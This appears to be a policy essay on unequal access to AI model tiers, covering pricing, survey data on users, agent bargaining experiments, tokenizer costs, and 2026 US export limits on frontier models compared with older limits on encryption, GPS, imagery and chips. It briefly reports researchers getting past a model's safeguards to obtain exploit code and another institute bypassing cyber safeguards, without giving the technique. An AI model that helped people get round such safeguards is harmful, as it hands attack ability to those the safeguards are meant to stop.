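|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (US) or spending (India) | $7,288 | Rs 16,488 | Rs 27,984 |
| Share taken by a $20 plan | 0.27% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Share taken by Go at the local price | 0.11% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

The $20 Plus plan takes 23 to 40 times as large a share of a family's budget in India as in the United States. Even Go, at its lower Indian price, takes at least five times the share that Plus takes in the United States.

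These figures are rough. They overstate the burden on families that save, who earn more than they spend, and spending has probably risen since the survey. But they use averages, which are usually higher than medians, so they make the plan look more affordable than it is for a typical family. Data For India's *Poverty of thought* reports that over 80% of Indians fall below a line of Rs 166 a day. A $20 plan would take 9% of the spending of four people exactly on that line, and most families have less to spend.

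The same problem affects comparisons across many countries. Our World in Data's *Incomes across the distribution* (2026) offers a convenient series of medians, but it measures income after taxes and benefits in rich countries and consumption in most poorer ones. An auditor who uses it should state which measure applies to each country.

Local prices matter too, since a rupee buys more in India than its exchange value would buy in America. Data For India's *The World Bank's estimates of poverty in India* gives a 2021 purchasing-power conversion factor of 20.09 rupees to the dollar. At that rate, paying Rs 1,800 for a $20 plan is like paying about $90 in the United States, and paying Rs 399 for Go is like paying about $20. An Indian Go subscriber therefore gives up about as much in other goods as an American Plus subscriber, usually from a much smaller budget, and gets the weaker model.

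Go still reached many people. OpenAI extended it from India to 170 more countries within about five months and described it as the company's fastest-growing plan. Go then offered ten times as many messages as the free plan. Text chats are now unlimited on both plans, so according to OpenAI, Go subscribers pay mainly for longer memory and more images, file uploads and data analysis.

A plan would have to cost between Rs 45 and Rs 77, or roughly 50 to 85 cents, to take the same share of an Indian household's budget as Plus takes of an American household's. At API prices, 50 cents buys a million output tokens from Claude Haiku 5.5 but only 12,500 from Fable 5.2. Regional pricing could make a small model affordable to far more people, but a provider that sold a flagship model at the same price would probably lose money on regular users.

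### Who pays and who uses the free plans

Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults in March 2026. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 31% had used ChatGPT. Only 4% paid for a ChatGPT subscription themselves, and 3% had one through an employer or school. Employers and schools provided Microsoft Copilot subscriptions to 10% of adults, twice the share who paid for their own. A person's job can therefore affect their access to paid tiers as much as their income does. But half of those who used AI for work relied on their own subscription or had none.

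There is reason to doubt small percentages in such surveys. When Ipsos asked about a made-up service called Clarity AI, 1% of respondents said an employer or school paid for their subscription to it, the same share as for Claude. And a quarter of ChatGPT subscribers said they had Pro, which then cost $200 a month.

Payment records avoid those mistakes. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that around 3% of the bank's customer households paid for AI services in early 2026, and that the median paying household spent $20 a month. Data from PNC Bank, reported in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, puts the share at about 2% of US households. However, bank records may miss subscriptions that people buy through an app store or as part of a larger software package.

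Paying for AI was most common among households with incomes above $125,000, but the typical amount spent grew fastest among those earning $75,000 to $125,000. The gap between the heaviest spenders and everyone else is widening. Stripe's *What Link data tells us about AI spending* reports that the top tenth of AI spenders using the company's digital wallet spent $183 a month in December 2025 and $359 in March 2026. Many were paying for tools to build things with AI, so some of this spending is probably business investment.

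Income also affects which service people use before they reach any paywall. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Ipsos survey, combined it with two later rounds to compare the household incomes of each service's weekly users:

| | Households with $100,000 or more | Households under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 50% | 24% |
| Claude users | 80% | 6% |
| ChatGPT users | 60% | 17% |
| Gemini users | 56% | 20% |
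| Meta AI users | 37% | 32% |

These figures include free users. Meta AI is the only service in the table whose users are poorer than the population, and over half of its users in the Ipsos survey had reached it through WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. An audit that compared only ChatGPT's free and paid plans would miss people who mainly use the assistant that came with their messaging app.

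Ipsos also found that, at least once a month, 34% of users had to wait before sending more messages and 18% were switched to a less capable or slower version. Another 25% didn't know whether they had been switched, so complaints will be a poor measure of how often switching happens.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, a study of conversations with a free chatbot, found that early users used it most often for schooling, especially in low-income countries. Where that pattern holds, many of the people affected by a free model's mistakes are students.

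### What a weaker model does to study, work and health

An audit of tiers needs to compare people who have a weaker AI model with people who have a stronger one. There is much less evidence on this than on the difference between having a model and not having one, which plenty of research has examined.

Some of the best-known results suggest that AI narrows gaps between workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied over 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. The least experienced agents gained the most, and the most experienced gained little. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2023) found that advice from a GPT-4 assistant widened the gap among small business owners in Kenya. Businesses that had been doing well improved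 by around 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

The two jobs help explain the difference. The support assistant suggested replies to a narrow range of questions, whereas the business owners had to choose their own questions and judge the advice. In both studies, everyone with access had the same tool. If the least skilled workers had used a weaker model than their colleagues, the levelling effect in the first study could have shrunk or disappeared.

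In education, a stronger model doesn't necessarily produce more learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high-school students one of two maths tools, both built on GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice, but when they lost access they scored 17% lower than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. A school might therefore do better with a cheap model set up as a tutor than with a flagship model that gives students the answers.

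In OpenAI's tests, the paid model does better on clinicians' tasks, but the scores don't establish how many patients come to harm. Test scores also don't measure time saved, and an audit of wages alone would leave out that benefit when people spend the time on leisure. Stanford GSB describes a study of browsing by more than 200,000 US households, in which younger and higher-income households used ChatGPT to get things done faster and spent the time they saved on leisure.

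A provider could measure a tier's effect directly by upgrading randomly chosen free users and comparing their results with those of free users who weren't upgraded. For example, a study might look for an improvement in exam scores of a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. It would need about 1,570 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Three months of Plus for the upgraded group would cost about $94,000 at the list price, a small sum for a company that wants to know whether its tiers affect education.

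### When one agent bargains with a stronger one

In bargaining, a stronger AI agent's gains can come partly at the expense of the person on the other side, whereas better answers for one patient don't make another patient's answers worse.

The most realistic test is the week-long market in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants exchanged goods for real in only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

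| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Each price effect was about 12–13% of the average price, which was $20.05. In one case, a seller's broken bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

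People with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as Opus users did, 4.06 against 4.05 on a scale where 4 was the middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 76%. But people would probably miss the disadvantage anyway, because a seller who gets $38 for a bike doesn't normally find out that another agent would have got $65.

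The volunteers were colleagues trading small items. Anthropic didn't compare either model with people bargaining for themselves, so Haiku users may still have done better than they would have alone. But the split resembles a real boundary between tiers, because Claude's free plan includes Haiku and Sonnet while Opus starts at $20 a month.

Simulations with more expensive goods gave similar results. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with deals between two strong agents, buyers with weak agents paid 1–2% more, and sellers with weak agents received 7–14% less. On a $10,000 car, paying 2% more adds $200, the price of ten months on a $20-a-month plan. Sellers' profits would fall by more than 7–14%, because the goods would still cost them the same.

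Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. The two weakest buyers went over budget in 6% and 12% of cases, while the strongest did so in under 3%. The problem was worse when the budget was low, so it would hurt poorer users most.

Capability alone doesn't determine how well a model negotiates. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations in which models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers got 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's flagship, though capable, was the weakest seller against other companies' flagships. Within OpenAI's range, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the cheaper GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share only from 37.9% to 35.2%.

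The level of patience the researchers assigned to each agent mattered far more than any of this, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain. Liang and Xu told both sides exactly how much each round of delay would cost, whereas Anthropic's volunteers asked for a tone or a style of haggling. That difference may be why the result seems to contradict Anthropic's finding about instructions.

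The experiment's most useful result for someone designing a cheap tier is that the lowest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Moving people from the bottom tier to the middle would remove nearly all of these losses, and a simple automatic check on whether a deal loses money could catch many of the rest. Free plans have newer models than those in the experiment, so a provider should test its current free model before letting it spend anyone's money.

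*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It presents neither as easy. With matching by ability, a person with a weak agent could lose access to the sellers with the best goods. A baseline service avoids that problem, and Liang and Xu's figures suggest that it wouldn't have to be a flagship model to prevent the worst losses.

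Agents could also reduce some existing inequalities. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that cheap consumer agents could compare prices and flag deceptive offers, and that falling costs could let a start-up do work that once needed a large staff. It also warns that dominant firms could use their private data to build better agents, attract more users and collect still more data. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the cheapest agents become.

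### Languages that need more tokens

When usage is billed by the token, two people on the same tier can pay different amounts for the same answer if they write in different languages. A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is usually trained on text with a lot of English, so it can store a common English word as one token but may break a word in another language into several. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that translations of the same text could differ in token count by up to 15 times.

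Newer tokenizers have reduced the difference. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in several languages:

| Language | Older tokenizer | GPT-4o tokenizer | Ratio to English, older | Ratio to English, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

One greeting can't establish an average, and later models may have different tokenizers. At these ratios, a reply that cost a developer $1 in English would cost $1.29 in Hindi and $1.88 in Telugu. A subscriber whose allowance depends on tokens would run out sooner, while someone with unlimited text chats wouldn't notice. The extra cost may be smaller for a reasoning model that does most of its private reasoning in English.

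A large buyer can get current figures by translating a few hundred of its own prompts, running them in each language and comparing the tokens billed. It should also check the quality of the answers, because equal token counts don't mean a model is equally good in both languages.

### Absolute gains and widening gaps

Free users can be better off than a year ago and further behind paying users at the same time. The evidence on tiers includes several changes of this kind:

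| Change | Free or poorer users | Gap with paying or richer users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's everyday model, August 2026 (score on clinicians' tasks) | From 38.4 to 44.1 | From 0 to 9.9 points |
| Text messages on ChatGPT Free, June to August 2026 | From 10 every five hours on the better model to unlimited | Narrower |
| Paid subscriptions in the United States over a year | Roughly doubled in every income group | Wider in percentage points |
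| Growth in ChatGPT use by country, to May 2025 | Over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest | Depends on the starting levels |
| Price of GPT-4-level ability | Down about 90% in 16 months | No direct evidence |

According to OpenAI, free and paying users had the same model for everyday chats before August, though Plus subscribers could already choose a stronger one for hard questions. The August update improved answers for free users and improved them more for paying users. However, free users caught up in the number of messages they could send. In June, New England Public Media (2026) reported that free users could send 10 messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a weaker model, while Plus users could send up to 1,280 a day.

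Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* reports that the share of cardholders who paid for AI subscriptions reached 2.4–3.7% in the income groups below $150,000 and about 5% above it. If the share doubled from 1.2% to 2.4% in the lowest group and from 2.5% to 5% in the highest, the gap between them grew from 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports fast growth in poor countries, but the gap with rich countries can widen even when use grows faster in poor ones. If use rose from 1% to 3% of people in a poor country and from 24% to 36% in a rich one, it would grow four times as fast in the poor country while the gap widened from 23 to 33 percentage points.

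Falling prices are the strongest reason for optimism about absolute gains. If the 90% fall that the Toulouse School of Economics reports continued at the same pace, then in about two years the ability a $20 plan offers today would cost an Indian family the same share of its budget as it now costs an American family. Subscription prices may not fall, however. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 since 2023, and OpenAI has used cheaper computing to improve the models on its plans. By the time the free plan offered today's flagship ability, the paid plans would probably offer something better.

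If paid models improve more than free ones, the effect on free users depends on the task. A better answer about a rash helps the person who asked, whatever paying users get. But job applicants compete with each other, so someone using a free model may have less chance of success, even with a better application, if other applicants' models improve more.

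## Government limits on who may have the strongest version

A government can also decide who gets the strongest model, whatever customers are willing to pay. Within two weeks in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The US government had earlier limited encryption, satellite navigation, satellite images and computer chips in similar ways, and those cases give some idea of what such limits achieve and what their drawbacks are.

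### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It describes a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

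The 30 days end when the partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have it before everyone else gets it, and the order has no end date.

An earlier draft of the order gave the government a longer window. Companies reportedly feared that this would delay products or stop them sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests (The Washington Times, 2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, reportedly opposed the draft. OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

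One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because an agency can still require a licence under another law, as one did ten days later.

### The directive that took Fable and Mythos offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a Commerce Department letter barring access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was switching both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed on sale.

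The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every other model the company tested, including Haiku 4.5, its smallest, could write the same exploit code. This is Anthropic's own account, but the government could check it because it names the models. If it is right, other models still had the ability that caused the alarm after the directive removed two products.

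The legal basis was unusual. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

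Mayer Brown thinks the risk finding has a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but finds no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce had also never treated access to an AI model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user never receives the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce didn't already have it.

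The form of the letter was more familiar, as Commerce regularly sends private notices telling one company that it needs a licence, mostly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government doesn't publish these letters and hadn't explained why it singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February.

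Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The case ended without resolving whether Commerce can issue such a directive again.

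On 26 June, Commerce exempted selected partners of Mythos 5 and their foreign staff. It withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. That wording leaves Commerce free to use the same powers if it decides the risk has risen.

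Anthropic also made concessions to get Fable back. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for joint research. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests more often.

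### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as the Mythos exemption, and at the government's request offered it only to a small group of partners. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the administration had to approve these customers. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" their participation with the government.

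The limit covered the whole family, including Luna, the smallest model. Even the flagship, Sol, was below the company's highest cyber risk level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this formalised government approval for the release of frontier models. The legal basis for each step was quite different:

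| Date | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Review before release | Executive order; voluntary |
| 12 June | Licence for any foreign user of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 restored to selected partners | Exemption from the licence |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners | None given; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 freed | Withdrawal of the licence requirement |
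| 8 July | Reported approval of GPT-5.6 for wide release | None given |

OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight. OpenAI's consent is therefore weak evidence that the process was voluntary in practice.

### The disputed list of trusted partners

The June order called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people who claimed the administration had begun deciding which companies could use new models. Quartz (2026) reported that Gold Eagle would have the authority to choose partners. Under the order, however, the clearinghouse only coordinates finding and fixing flaws, and developers and officials choose partners together.

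A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as a direct conflict with CNBC's sources. But both accounts could be true, since a government can choose who gets a model early without approving its eventual release.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents. The framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or that risk. During the 30-day review, a covered model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limited access for employees.

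Companies outside the meetings had to guess at the rules, because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the partner programme "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a start-up may not know whether its model is covered.

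Allies were also unsure of their access. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in late September the White House wanted the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them. The institute had repeatedly got past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, so delaying its tests could leave developers with less time to fix such problems before launch.

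By December, neither Fable nor GPT-5.6 was under the June restrictions, and their successors were on general sale. The order and the reporting up to early October give no criteria for becoming a trusted partner and no way to challenge a refusal. The order also expressly creates no rights enforceable in court.

### Four older limits

Governments have more experience limiting people to weaker versions than banning access outright. The table summarizes four US cases, with satellite images split into two entries because the rules differed.

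| Limit | Who got the weaker version | Substitutes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit encryption | Users outside the US and Canada | Foreign products; copied US software | 1992–2000 |
| Degraded GPS | All civilians | Correction stations; Russia's GLONASS | 1990–2000, with a gap |
| Satellite images at 50 cm | Buyers other than the US government and those it approved | Aerial photographs; foreign satellites | Until 2014, then 25 cm |
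| Satellite images of Israel and the Palestinian territories at 2 m | Buyers of US commercial images | French and South Korean satellites | 1996–2020 |
| Nvidia chips for China | Buyers in China | Huawei chips; smuggled or rented Nvidia chips | From 2022, with changing rules |

### Export encryption and its remnants

In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. From 1992, a company could get quick approval to export mass-market software if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit one abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez used a network of computers to search for the key to a Netscape session and broke it in eight days.

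People abroad were soon able to get strong encryption despite the US export rules. The encryption program PGP spread overseas soon after its release in 1991. Its supporters later exported the source code as printed books, which the rules allowed, and scanned it back into computers. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. The US National Research Council had suggested in 1996 that the rules were costing American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

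The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000, but many web servers kept supporting the old export settings so that old browsers could still connect. Those settings also capped the public keys that start a secure connection at 512 bits. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these short keys. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter their opening messages so that the server used an export-grade key, then break that key and read the traffic.

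When researchers announced the FREAK attack, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export keys. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that, after a week of preparatory calculations for the Logjam attack, they could break individual connections in about a minute. By then the export limit had been gone for 15 years, and the attacks could affect Americans as easily as foreigners.

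A weakened AI model could leave similar remnants if other software depended on it. A company might build its products around a restricted model that is easy to manipulate and keep using it long after the better one became available. A provider that makes a special version for a restricted market should therefore set a date for retiring it.

### Degraded GPS

From 1990 the US military deliberately added clock errors to the civilian GPS signal, which left civilian positions accurate only to within about 100 metres. A GPS receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, so a clock error of 100 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by about 30 metres. Military receivers with the right key could remove the errors.

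The limit soon caused problems for the military itself. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the military didn't have enough of its own receivers and bought civilian ones for its troops, so it switched the errors off for almost a year. Civilians also found a way to correct the errors. A station at a known location could measure the error in each satellite's signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for ships, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part was adding.

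In 1996 the US government promised to stop degrading civilian GPS signals within ten years, and President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000. Accuracy on existing receivers improved overnight to roughly 10–20 metres. Clinton explained that the military could now deny GPS signals in a particular region when security required it, so it no longer had to degrade them worldwide. By then Europe was planning its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on one controlled by a foreign military.

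### Blurred satellite images

Satellite operators need a US licence, which can limit the detail in the images they sell. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could record details 41 centimetres across. Its operator had to blur the images to 50 centimetres for most customers, while the US government could have the originals. The blurred images were damaged goods in the economic sense, though a regulator, not the seller, had required the lower quality. In 2014 the Commerce Department relaxed the limit to 25 centimetres after American operators complained that they were falling behind foreign competitors.

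A stricter rule applied to Israel and, in practice, the Palestinian territories. A 1996 law, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, stopped American companies from selling images more detailed than those available from foreign commercial sources. Regulators set the limit at two metres per pixel and relaxed it to 40 centimetres in 2020. A parked car covers about two pixels at two metres and about fifty at 40 centimetres.

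The law tied the restriction to the images available from foreign sellers, but regulators were slow to update it. Images from French satellites were on sale at a resolution of around 50 centimetres by 2012. Archaeologists Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley pointed this out in 2018 because the limit hindered efforts to record damage to ancient sites. For about eight years, American companies had to sell less detailed images than their foreign competitors, and anyone who wanted the detail for a harmful purpose could buy it in France.

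The US licensing rules adopted in 2020 handle this problem much better. They put few limits on a satellite whose images are similar to those available from foreign sources. If a satellite's capability is entirely new, the government can impose temporary conditions for a year and extend them to at most three years in total.

### Chips made to fit the rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it combined high computing power with a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with the same computing power but a connection of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a similar version of the H100.

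Developers could work around slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside part of each chip to manage communication with the others. By DeepSeek's estimate, the final training run used about $5.6 million of chip time. V3 matched GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price, so the restricted chips helped produce a strong substitute for American AI.

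The government closed this gap in October 2023, after Chinese companies had had about a year to buy the chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's computing power but moved data to and from memory faster. This made it poor for training models but quite good for running them for customers, since writing answers depends mostly on memory speed. Whether the rules failed depends on whether the government wanted to stop China from building advanced models or from using them.

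In April 2025 the US government also required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. US officials began granting licences that summer, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. This was at least the fourth set of terms in just over three years, and such frequent changes made it risky to design a product for any one set.

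### What to ask before restricting a model

A decision-maker should first ask whether people can copy the restricted version. Governments could no longer contain encryption software as soon as one person abroad had a copy. A closed model is easier to restrict because it runs on its provider's computers, although rivals can train their own models on its answers and thieves can steal its parameters. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it is practically impossible to recall them. The August framework reflects this by not restricting released open models, but it also exempts the kind of release that nobody can reverse.

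Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a short restriction on a new ability can allow time for repairs. If an equally capable open model will appear in five months, a one-month limit keeps the ability from most attackers for that month. A limit still in place in the sixth month would mainly affect people who obey it, because attackers could use the open model.

The comparison has to concern the particular ability, not the model's overall rank. In June, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could write the same exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. A few days of testing before the directive would have revealed that. Officials might still have worried about what else a better jailbreak could unlock, but they would have had to explain that concern directly.

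Nationality was a poor criterion for access in June because Anthropic couldn't verify it, and because it excluded allied hospitals and Anthropic's own engineers along with hostile intelligence services. Providers' own vetting programmes try to check what applicants do with the model, which is slower but addresses the risk much more directly. The June order directs officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models where appropriate. Because the list is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether such organisations got access or whether it went mainly to companies with good connections in Washington.

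Finally, the limit needs an end date. Degraded GPS and export encryption each lasted years after substitutes had appeared, and the two-metre image rule lasted longest even though the law linked it to foreign competition. The 2020 satellite rules avoid this by ending a limit after one year unless the government acts to extend it, so users don't have to campaign for its removal. For AI, where a new generation arrives every few months, even one year is probably too long. A thirty-day limit, renewable only if the government can point to a measured ability that no available model has, would be closer to the pace of the technology.

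A large buyer outside the United States should also ask what happens on the day access stops, because the June directive gave customers no notice. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that the directive damaged the administration's own plan to export American AI, at a time when other countries already wanted to depend less on US technology. A hospital group in Canada or India can reduce this risk by keeping a second model tested and ready for the same tasks, either one from another country or an open-weight one on its own servers.

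### Temporary step or permanent default

The government's security case is based on real abilities. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), explaining the June order, warned that such models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Withdrawing a model after release can't undo the harm attackers have already done with it, and competition gives companies a reason to release early. Developers also can't easily judge what their models add to the threats that intelligence agencies know about.

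OpenAI accepted the limited release as a short-term step but wrote that it shouldn't "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and partners who need them. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but some of the government's allies agreed. Sacks warned that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Even the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whose office helps run the process, spoke against overregulation in October, according to Starks' *National cyber director* (2026).

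Anthropic's position differs from OpenAI's. It objected to the June directive but wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a transparent, fair law based on technical facts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The security case supports a pause when tests find a dangerous new ability and defenders can use the time to make repairs. It is much weaker support for a secret list with no end date, or for holding back a small model such as Luna along with the flagship without showing that it poses a similar danger. OpenAI's objection is strongest against those practices. It is weaker against a brief, published process, because a two-week delay does little harm to most customers, while an attack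 on a hospital or power grid during those weeks could be very harmful.

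## Rules and public funding that widen access or set a safety minimum

Governments can also set a minimum standard for a provider's cheapest version, forbid providers from treating some customers worse than others, or pay for a good plan for people who can't afford one. Each approach has precedents in other industries. A company facing such a rule may improve its cheap product, raise the price or stop selling it.

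The right measure depends on the problem. If a free model is too easy to manipulate, cutting the price of the $20 plan won't help people who stay on the free one, and a safety rule won't help a student who can't afford the model she needs.

### Generic medicines and a missing cockpit alert

Generic medicines show how a cheap product can be tested to make sure it is good enough. Since 1984, a US manufacturer has been able to skip most of the original drug's clinical trials if its copy delivers the same amount of the same active ingredient to the body at the same rate. Volunteers take both versions, and researchers measure the drug in their blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two measurements must lie entirely between 80% and 125%, so a copy that actually delivered 20% less would almost always fail. In about 2,000 such studies, the average difference in total absorption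 was around 3.5%. Generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is a non-inferiority test, but the 125% limit would be hard to copy. If the flagship broke the rules on 4% of prompts, showing that the cheaper model stayed below 5% would take about 4,750 prompts per model. If the flagship failed on 0.2%, testing for the same ratio would take nearly 100,000 prompts per model. A regulator would have to accept a larger ratio for rare failures or use harder prompts.

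American pharmacists can usually substitute an approved generic for a brand-name drug without asking the doctor. AI regulators could adopt a similar rule, under which a provider could switch a subscriber to another model without notice only if the replacement had passed an equivalence test. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the AI safety laws of California and New York contain such a rule.

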